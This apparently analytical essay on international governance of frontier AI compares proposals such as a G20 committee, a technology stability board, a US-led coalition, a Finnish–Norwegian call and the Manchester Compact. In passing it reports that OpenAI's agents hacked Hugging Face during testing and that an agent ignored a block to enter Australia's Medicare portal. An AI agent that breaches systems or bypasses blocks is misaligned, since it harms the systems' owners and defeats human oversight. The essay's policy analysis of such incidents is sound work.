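A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, and a government can restrict who may use it. In June 2026, the week before the G7 summit in Evian, Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models. He cited national security, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

The order showed how quickly one government can act when it has authority over the developer, and how that action can hurt everyone else. Security experts worried that attackers could use Mythos to find flaws in software, but defenders needed the same ability to repair those flaws first. A European bank that lost access to Mythos was no safer from attackers using other models.

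At Evian, G7 leaders discussed a scheme that would let "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the restricted models to strengthen their cyber defences. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that access was in both America's and Europe's interest because their financial systems are connected.

Foreign users later regained access, but there is no clear public evidence that the G7 caused this. Reuters reported talks about a scheme but no agreement to create one, and the decision was always the American government's to make. The summit may have helped, since it let the other leaders meet Trump within about a week of his order. Lobbying by Anthropic and its customers could explain the reversal just as well. An American document that restored access to a list of trusted partners would be much better evidence of the G7's influence.

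The same dispute could be more dangerous in an emergency. If a model helped attackers break into hospital computer systems in several countries, specialists outside the United States might need access to the model to find the weakness and test a repair. The US government might react by cutting off their access. G7 leaders could decide in advance which testing institutes and cyber agencies would keep access, so they would not have to negotiate it during the attack.

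### The Security Council and the G7 exercises

The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, the same day that Albanese, in New York, revealed the Medicare incident. Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the session, according to Asianet Newsable. The Council had held its first meeting on AI in July 2023.

The UN Security Council has stronger formal powers to act in an emergency than any other international body. It can meet within hours, and it could order all states to shut down a dangerous system or cut off the people running it, unless the United States, China or another permanent member vetoed the order. But it has no technical staff to confirm what had happened. In September it heard from two executives but does not appear to have given any UN body a role in responding to AI incidents.

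The G7's finance ministers discussed AI in August and now plan to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks to finance, in which officials talk through an imaginary crisis without touching real systems. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced the plan after the ministers met central bank governors in Bangkok on 15 October, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The ministers had not announced a date for the exercises as of the mid-October report.

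The ministers can build on earlier exercises. The G7 ran a joint exercise on a cross-border cyberattack in 2019, and its cyber expert group completed another simulation on 18 May 2026. Finance ministries know how to reach one another and their banks, but they may not know whom to call at OpenAI or Anthropic outside working hours. The email to a public mailbox in September suggests that developers have the same problem with governments. An AI exercise could reveal these gaps in an afternoon, but only if developers took part.

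Finance is also an easier subject for the G7 than an AI attack on hospitals or power stations in several countries, for which no comparable group of officials exists. Leaders could arrange a wider exercise in which their offices, cyber agencies and AI institutes must decide together whether to ask a developer to shut down a model that millions of people use.

### Who investigates afterwards

OpenAI largely decided how outsiders would investigate the breach of Hugging Face. In a 29 July update to its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. The groups published 91 pages on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

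That period covers the attack but leaves out the alert of 27 June, the discovery of 5 July and OpenAI's response after 19 July. OpenAI might have prevented the attack if it had made different decisions on the first two dates, and its decisions after 19 July affected how quickly it contained its agents. OpenAI describes these decisions in its own public report, but the outside researchers were not asked to judge them.

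Australia's government opened its own forensic investigation, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency. The investigators can examine the government's computers without anyone else's permission, but to learn why the agent ignored the block, they would probably need records from OpenAI, a foreign company.

Aviation has a better arrangement for investigating accidents. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries that designed, built and registered the aircraft have a right to take part. Investigators look for causes, leave blame to the courts, and normally send out a preliminary report within 30 days. If AI had similar rules, Australia would have led the Medicare inquiry, with American officials and OpenAI's engineers taking part.

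Leaders could promise one another this kind of access at a summit, but they would still need domestic laws to make companies cooperate. Regulators require aircraft to carry flight recorders, whereas an AI inquiry would depend on what the developer had chosen to log and how long it had kept the files.

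## The proposals for frontier AI compared

Five proposals would give an international institution or agreement a role in controlling frontier AI. The oldest is an academic policy brief from 2020 that no government has adopted. The newest has a scheduled signing date and city but no published text. The Trump administration thinks none of them is needed, because national governments can act alone and talk to one another directly.

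### A G20 committee to coordinate existing bodies

*Policy brief: the creation of a G20 coordinating committee for the governance of artificial intelligence* (2020), by Thorsten Jelinek, Wendell Wallach and Danil Kerimi, made the most modest proposal. Many organisations were writing principles for AI, but nobody made sure that they fitted together. The committee would plan and coordinate other organisations' work on behalf of the G20, whose leaders include the presidents of the United States and China. It would not regulate companies or test models.

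Wallach, an ethicist, had proposed something similar in 2015 with the lawyer Gary Marchant. They wanted committees to follow an emerging technology as a whole, find the gaps between the agencies dealing with parts of it, and persuade those agencies to fill them.

There is more to coordinate now than in 2020. For example, the network of AI institutes and a Chinese research academy are each developing ways to test models, and a G20 committee could ask both to try their methods on the same model.

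The proposal's weakness is that the committee would answer to the G20 presidency, whose priorities can change every year. No existing body sets a level of capability at which a developer must hold a model back, so the committee would also have to find one willing to do so before it had any such work to coordinate. No G20 presidency appears to have taken up the idea.

### Canada's technology stability board

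Canadians were suggesting a board of this kind well before Mark Carney became prime minister. In 2019 Robert Fay, a former Bank of Canada official at the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, proposed a "digital stability board" for online platforms, data and AI. It would coordinate standards across countries, watch for new risks and advise governments on good practice. Fay modelled it on the Financial Stability Board, which has a similar role in finance.

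*The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by Ian Bremmer, who heads the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI developer Inflection, gave the idea a larger role. Their "geotechnology stability board" would help national regulators prevent and respond to AI crises. It would also deal directly with the largest technology companies, as financial authorities do with banks that are too big to fail. Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted a scientific panel and arms-control talks between the United States and China, and they did not expect the board alone to manage the rivalry between the two powers.

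The Canadian government's version would evaluate models before their release, according to a Canadian Press report on BNN Bloomberg. That goes beyond the Financial Stability Board, which does not inspect banks itself. A board that did its own testing would need specialists, computing power and secure access to unreleased models, and would probably cost far more than the Financial Stability Board. It could save money by collecting results from its members' AI safety institutes, but then it would know only what developers had let each institute see. Canada does not appear to have said which approach it prefers.

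Canada has not named the members either. AI minister Evan Solomon called a meeting of "like-minded" ministers on 18 September, according to *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, and in December he said Canada was working with its allies. This suggests a narrower group than the Financial Stability Board, which includes China. Solomon has also discussed AI safety with G20 governments, so he may still hope for a wider group.

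The partnership with Britain is the most concrete step so far. The two governments agreed in October to develop compatible security standards, share sensitive information through their intelligence alliance and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. If a few more countries joined, they would have begun much of the board's technical work without founding one, but they would still lack an agreed procedure for a model that failed a test.

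### The lunch at Evian

The board's recent history probably starts with a lunch at Evian on 17 June 2026, where G7 leaders and their guests spent several hours with the heads of the main AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the first executive to speak, suggested an international forum, possibly led by the United States, to set standards for advanced models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). An OpenAI official said Carney compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired.

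Two people told CNBC that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an American-led coalition to shape international rules (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Hassabis described the coalition as a "U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies.

The lunch was private, so most of what is known about it comes from people with a stake in the result. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that countries and companies were "coalescing" around a forum for democratic countries. But the leaders made no binding commitments, and in their written statement that day they asked finance officials only to discuss AI further. The American government does not appear to have started building a coalition since then.

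Lehane also hoped that common standards would keep frontier models available to participating countries. This mattered because Washington had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models a week earlier. A government that joined and adopted the standards could expect its banks and hospitals to keep the tools they use for defence. This gives America's allies a strong incentive to join, but it gives American developers, who already have the models, much less reason to accept limits.

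The coalition would exclude China, at least at first. In September the US asked the G20 for no new oversight bodies. The coalition could still be compatible with that request if its standards helped American companies sell abroad and did not restrict what they could build.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that G7 leaders accept the executives' offer on AI standards only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. Technical standards usually describe how products work together, which mainly helps the companies sell in countries with different rules. The paper also recommends "behavioral" standards for how companies treat others, such as giving outside application developers a connection to their models, opening up access to computing power, and submitting to audits.

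For precedents, Brookings points to the Financial Action Task Force, whose lists can cut a country off from banks, and to the Basel Committee. Central bank governors founded the committee in 1974, though Brookings wrongly says the G7 created it after the 2008 crisis. The comparison still shows that enforcing an AI standard would depend on each member's legislature, above all the US Congress. National regulators turned the Basel III rules into law for their own banks, and even so the rules remain incomplete.

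A company could reply that conflicting national laws would leave everyone worse off, and Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". It could also reply that governments can adopt a voluntary standard much sooner. The argument about speed is somewhat persuasive for testing methods, which specialists will need to revise often. It is less persuasive for the decision to hold back a model, because a careful company loses business to a careless one unless both have to obey. The behavioural standards Brookings describes also deal mostly with competition, so a coalition could meet both of Brookings's conditions and still have no rule about dangerous capabilities.

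### The call from Finland and Norway

On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a short appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so some reports overstated the number of countries.

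The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and review by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

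The call's wording leaves most of the design open. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call does not create a UN agency, define any thresholds or set up a compulsory testing system. The call asks companies for mandatory tests, although only governments can make a test mandatory. "Enable verification" could mean anything from inspectors in a laboratory to a shared method that national institutes use in their own countries.

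Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also prefers that model, within the UN, but told Politico that the sponsors should keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because of the UN link. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which summarises the interview, interprets this as a reference to Trump's dislike of the UN. Støre would like the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency to take up the subject because they are more focused than the UN. The two sponsors have therefore not settled whether they want a universal body or a smaller one that others can join.

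The call has broad support but lacks the countries that matter most. Neither the United States nor China has signed, and the President of the Republic of Finland does not list Britain or France either. Of the G20's 19 member countries, only Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye are on the list. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the proposal (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026), and more leaders can still sign it.

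Critics have attacked the call mainly for being too slow. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He thinks society is losing control of the companies rather than the technology (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, called for more immediate pressure on companies in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026). Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The call does not ask anyone to stop or slow that work.

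The IAEA's history supports Spielkamp on timing. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, and it opened in 1957. It gained the power to inspect all the nuclear material in most countries only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

The first two requests do not have to wait for the third. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Stubb took part by video. The pledge took seven weeks to agree, though it has the same weakness as the companies' promises in Seoul.

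The former G20 sherpa writing in IPS Journal thinks the proposal should go further, with compulsory registers of AI risks, an emergency mechanism and an independent technical body. The technical body matters most for verification, because an agency without its own experts would have to accept what a developer, or the developer's government, told it about a model.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain did not sign the call, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham had already begun to describe his own plan. On the eve of the UN General Assembly, he said that Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker" on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). In his speech to the Assembly, he promised to seek a single set of global principles and standards (Diena.lt, *JK pirmininkaujant G20 bus dirbama prie DI saugumo standartų*).

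He gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four safeguards that he wants countries to agree on:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
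4. AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree the compact in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. The first step is for Britain's AI Security Institute to publish, before the Miami summit opens on 14 December, details of new international standards for governments to discuss. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to the companies, which could use it for independent evaluations.

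A warning from the AI Security Institute (2026) prompted some of the urgency. Burnham's office published the institute's letter, dated 29 November, on the day he spoke. The institute thinks AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it is "highly uncertain". It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

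Few people seem to know what legal form the compact would take. Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a long Politico report, describes a two-stage plan. Governments would start with technical standards, many already under discussion, that AI companies could largely police themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would follow, though the United States, China or both would probably resist it. One person familiar with the talks described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing", a phrase The National also uses.

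A G20 agreement needs the consent of the United States and China, so Britain might have to remove whatever they dislike. A coalition of the willing could agree on something stricter, but it might not cover the leading developers. Burnham could combine the two by asking the whole G20 to accept general principles while a smaller group signed firmer commitments. The Nuclear Security Summits did this with "gift baskets", which were joint commitments made by smaller groups of countries.

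The two stages are also in tension with the third safeguard, because independent experts can't check anything under standards that companies police themselves unless those standards also require companies to give them access. Burnham's government could settle this in the documents its institute is about to publish.

The plan has critics in Britain. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a cross-party group on AI, thinks the four principles need much more work, according to Enikos. An unnamed Labour MP called the approach a mess and said neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. Burnham and his staff put together the principles over the weekend before he presented them. Andrew Strait, who worked at the institute until August, expects something less than complete standards at first, because those would take years.

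Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards, yet he plans to sign them that month. Jonathan Black, a former British G20 sherpa, expects only something very general from Miami, where no separate session on technology is planned. Sherpas usually shape the following summit at their meetings in December or January and again in March. Those meetings offer Britain a better chance of an earlier result than Miami does.

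Britain has more technical capacity than most governments with such ambitions. The American testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV. The latest British budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence, including protecting schools and hospitals. This money could pay for much of the work on standards, but Britain would still need the consent of foreign developers.

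Companies are more supportive of the idea than the US or Chinese government. In an essay published in November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include testing, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK. On 4 December, executives from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others attended a reception at Buckingham Palace for a set of principles sponsored by King Charles. One principle is that developers and users of AI should share responsibility for harm they could have foreseen. The principles are not meant to become regulation, which may be one reason so many companies attended.

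### The case for national action

President Trump took the opposite position in September, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He had acknowledged some of AI's risks but dismissed warnings about human extinction as a hoax. His science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, gave the UN Security Council a more general reason: "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand" (IPS Journal).

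The administration's argument is roughly that governments know too little about frontier AI to write good rules for the whole world, and that a bad international rule is hard to withdraw. In its view, existing law and sector regulators can deal with most harms. It also does not want foreign governments to slow American companies down while the United States competes with China. Where a danger crosses borders, it thinks the governments concerned can talk directly, as Washington and Beijing plan to do through their incident channel. Britain and the United States agreed in September on a similar arrangement, a partnership to use AI to defend essential infrastructure.

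Some of the evidence from 2026 supports this, above all the speed of Trump's order restricting access to Anthropic's models.

Spielkamp also wants to start with national and European law, but for nearly the opposite reason. He argues that the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable under the EU's rules and existing laws against computer intrusion. He expects the reckless behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions. Trump's supporters and AlgorithmWatch agree that governments have enough power, but disagree about whether they should use it.

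National action has two gaps. First, a government can usually act only against companies within its reach. Australia, for example, could not have ordered OpenAI to monitor its agents more closely before one of them entered the Medicare portal. Second, a government might not act even against its own companies. In the United States, testing before release was voluntary in September, and the June order restricted foreign customers without making the models safer.

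Kratsios's point about understanding is a stronger argument against writing detailed rules too early than against a body whose job is to find things out. The former sherpa's answer is to decide what an international body must do, then give it the expertise and money to do it.

### One institution or several

Even if governments accept that national action is not enough, they would still have to choose between a central institution and a collection of smaller ones. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined this choice in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), using the history of institutions for trade, the environment and security.

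A central institution has two advantages. It can have enough political weight to stand up to other organisations, and it is cheaper to take part in, since a small country can send experts to one meeting more easily than to ten. Low participation is a problem in AI governance, where most countries have been absent from the main discussions outside the UN.

But central institutions are slow to build and hard to change, and when one fails there may be nothing to replace it. Strict membership rules also keep some countries out, while rules that everyone accepts are often too weak to matter. Cihon and colleagues thought other effects would depend on the design. For instance, a central body can stop governments from taking a dispute to whichever forum suits them, but moving to another forum sometimes produces a better result.

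They concluded that a well-designed institution for a coherent set of issues could help, but that a bad one governments could not get rid of might be worse than having many separate bodies. In 2020 they expected fragmentation to continue and recommended watching whether these bodies were learning to work together.

The July breach of Hugging Face shows how an institution's design can go out of date. Most current proposals centre on testing a model before its release, but OpenAI's agents caused the breach during testing, before the company had released anything. An agency whose founding treaty covered only release would have had no authority over the breach, and its members might have needed years to amend the treaty. A looser body could have changed its work programme at its next meeting.

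The evidence since 2020 on whether separate bodies coordinate is mixed. The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* share a leader and reached similar findings. Governments have been less consistent. Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye endorsed the Carolina Principles at the start of September and signed the Finnish–Norwegian call three weeks later. The two positions are compatible because the published Principles do not forbid new institutions, but another government would have trouble working out what the four want.

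There is a case for a central body to do a few narrow jobs that suffer when several organisations do them differently, such as receiving incident reports or defining capability thresholds. With two definitions of "dangerous", for example, a developer could choose the more lenient one. Research, training and help for poorer countries can remain with many organisations, since having two training programmes does no harm.

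### The designs against the four tasks

The table compares how the proposals would assign the four tasks of AI governance. It also shows what their sponsors have not decided.

| Design | Setting direction | Technical work | Money and authority | Checking promises | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 coordinating committee | G20 leaders | Existing bodies | None of its own | Not part of its main task | Jelinek, Wallach and Kerimi |
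| Technology stability board | Undecided; Canada has approached the G7 and G20 | Evaluates models before release | Undecided | Undecided; its model uses peer review | Canadian Press; Global News |
| US-led coalition | United States and allies | Companies and governments write standards | Access to American models as an incentive | None proposed by the companies; Brookings wants enforcement | Semafor; Brookings |
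| International agency | UN members, who meet when models cross thresholds | Sets standards | Undecided | "Enables verification", by means not yet defined | President of the Republic of Finland |
| Manchester Compact | G20 leaders, or a coalition | Britain's AI Security Institute drafts standards | Each government's own | Independent experts check developers; nobody named to check governments | 10 Downing Street |
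| National action and bilateral talks | Each government | National testing centres and developers | Each government's own | Domestic regulators and courts; nothing between states | WSOC-TV; IPS Journal |

The column on money and authority has the fewest firm entries. No sponsor has published a budget for an international body or proposed that governments give it the power to stop a model's release. The proposals agree much more closely on technical work, and most could use the same specialists, since few people outside the companies and the existing institutes can test a frontier model.

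### A dangerous model ten days before release

Suppose an American developer plans to release a model in ten days. In a final test, its staff find that the model can break into a typical hospital's computer systems and shut them down without human help. Suppose also that the United States is a member of whichever proposed institution is being considered. This assumption favors most of the proposals, but it shows what each could do at its best.

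If countries act only on their own, the developer decides first. Its safety framework probably calls for more safeguards, though the wording may give managers a lot of discretion. A duty to report incidents might not apply, because no incident has occurred yet. If the company tells the US government, the president could try to restrict the model within days, as he did in June. Hospitals in other countries would depend on the US government to warn their governments. Even a working incident channel with China might not be used for the warning, unless the two sides had agreed that a test result counts as an incident.

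A G20 coordinating committee would do nothing in those ten days. It would have helped earlier, if it had persuaded some organisation to define the level at which a developer should stop. The company's staff would then know they had crossed an agreed line and would not have to argue about where to draw one.

Canada's board might have found the problem itself if it had tested the model first. It could also repeat the company's test, which would help if managers doubted the result. The board would then tell its members, and the American government would have to decide what to do. A model that can shut down hospitals would interest intelligence agencies, so the developer might hesitate to give details to a board with many members. The board would need rules on who sees a full report and who receives only a warning.

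The US-led coalition could have a standard that forbids the release. But the penalty its supporters have in mind, loss of access to American models, would fall on foreign countries, not an American company. Unless Congress had made the standard law, the developer could ignore it and risk only its reputation. China would be outside the coalition and might first learn of the danger from the news, even though its hospitals could be at risk.

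Only the proposed agency's sponsors have described something close to this situation. The agency would convene states because the model has crossed a capability threshold. If nearly all UN members belonged to the agency, Chinese and Kenyan officials would hear the same facts as American ones. But ten days is very little time for someone to report the finding, the agency to confirm it, and governments to assemble. The meeting might be more useful for dealing with the next developer to build such a model than for stopping this one.

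Under the Manchester Compact, the company would be expected to tell governments promptly, and an independent evaluator such as Britain's institute could check the result. The evaluator's specialists might also help to fix the weaknesses in hospital software before anyone exploited them. The compact would not oblige the American government to delay the release, though a president who had signed it might find it awkward to do nothing.

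In each version, only the developer or the American government can stop the release. The versions differ in who else finds out in time to prepare and whether anyone independent has checked the test.

The result is different if the developer is in a smaller country. Its government might have the legal power to delay the model but no specialists able to judge it. A board or agency with its own testers could then assess the model for the government. The outside test could also help the company by showing that its staff had been wrong and that the model was safe to release.

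The hardest case is a developer that finds the capability and tells nobody, because none of the pledges or reporting rules would reveal it. An evaluator would have to test the model independently, with enough access and time to find what the company's own staff had found. The Finnish–Norwegian call asks companies to grant "sufficient access" but does not specify who would decide what is sufficient.
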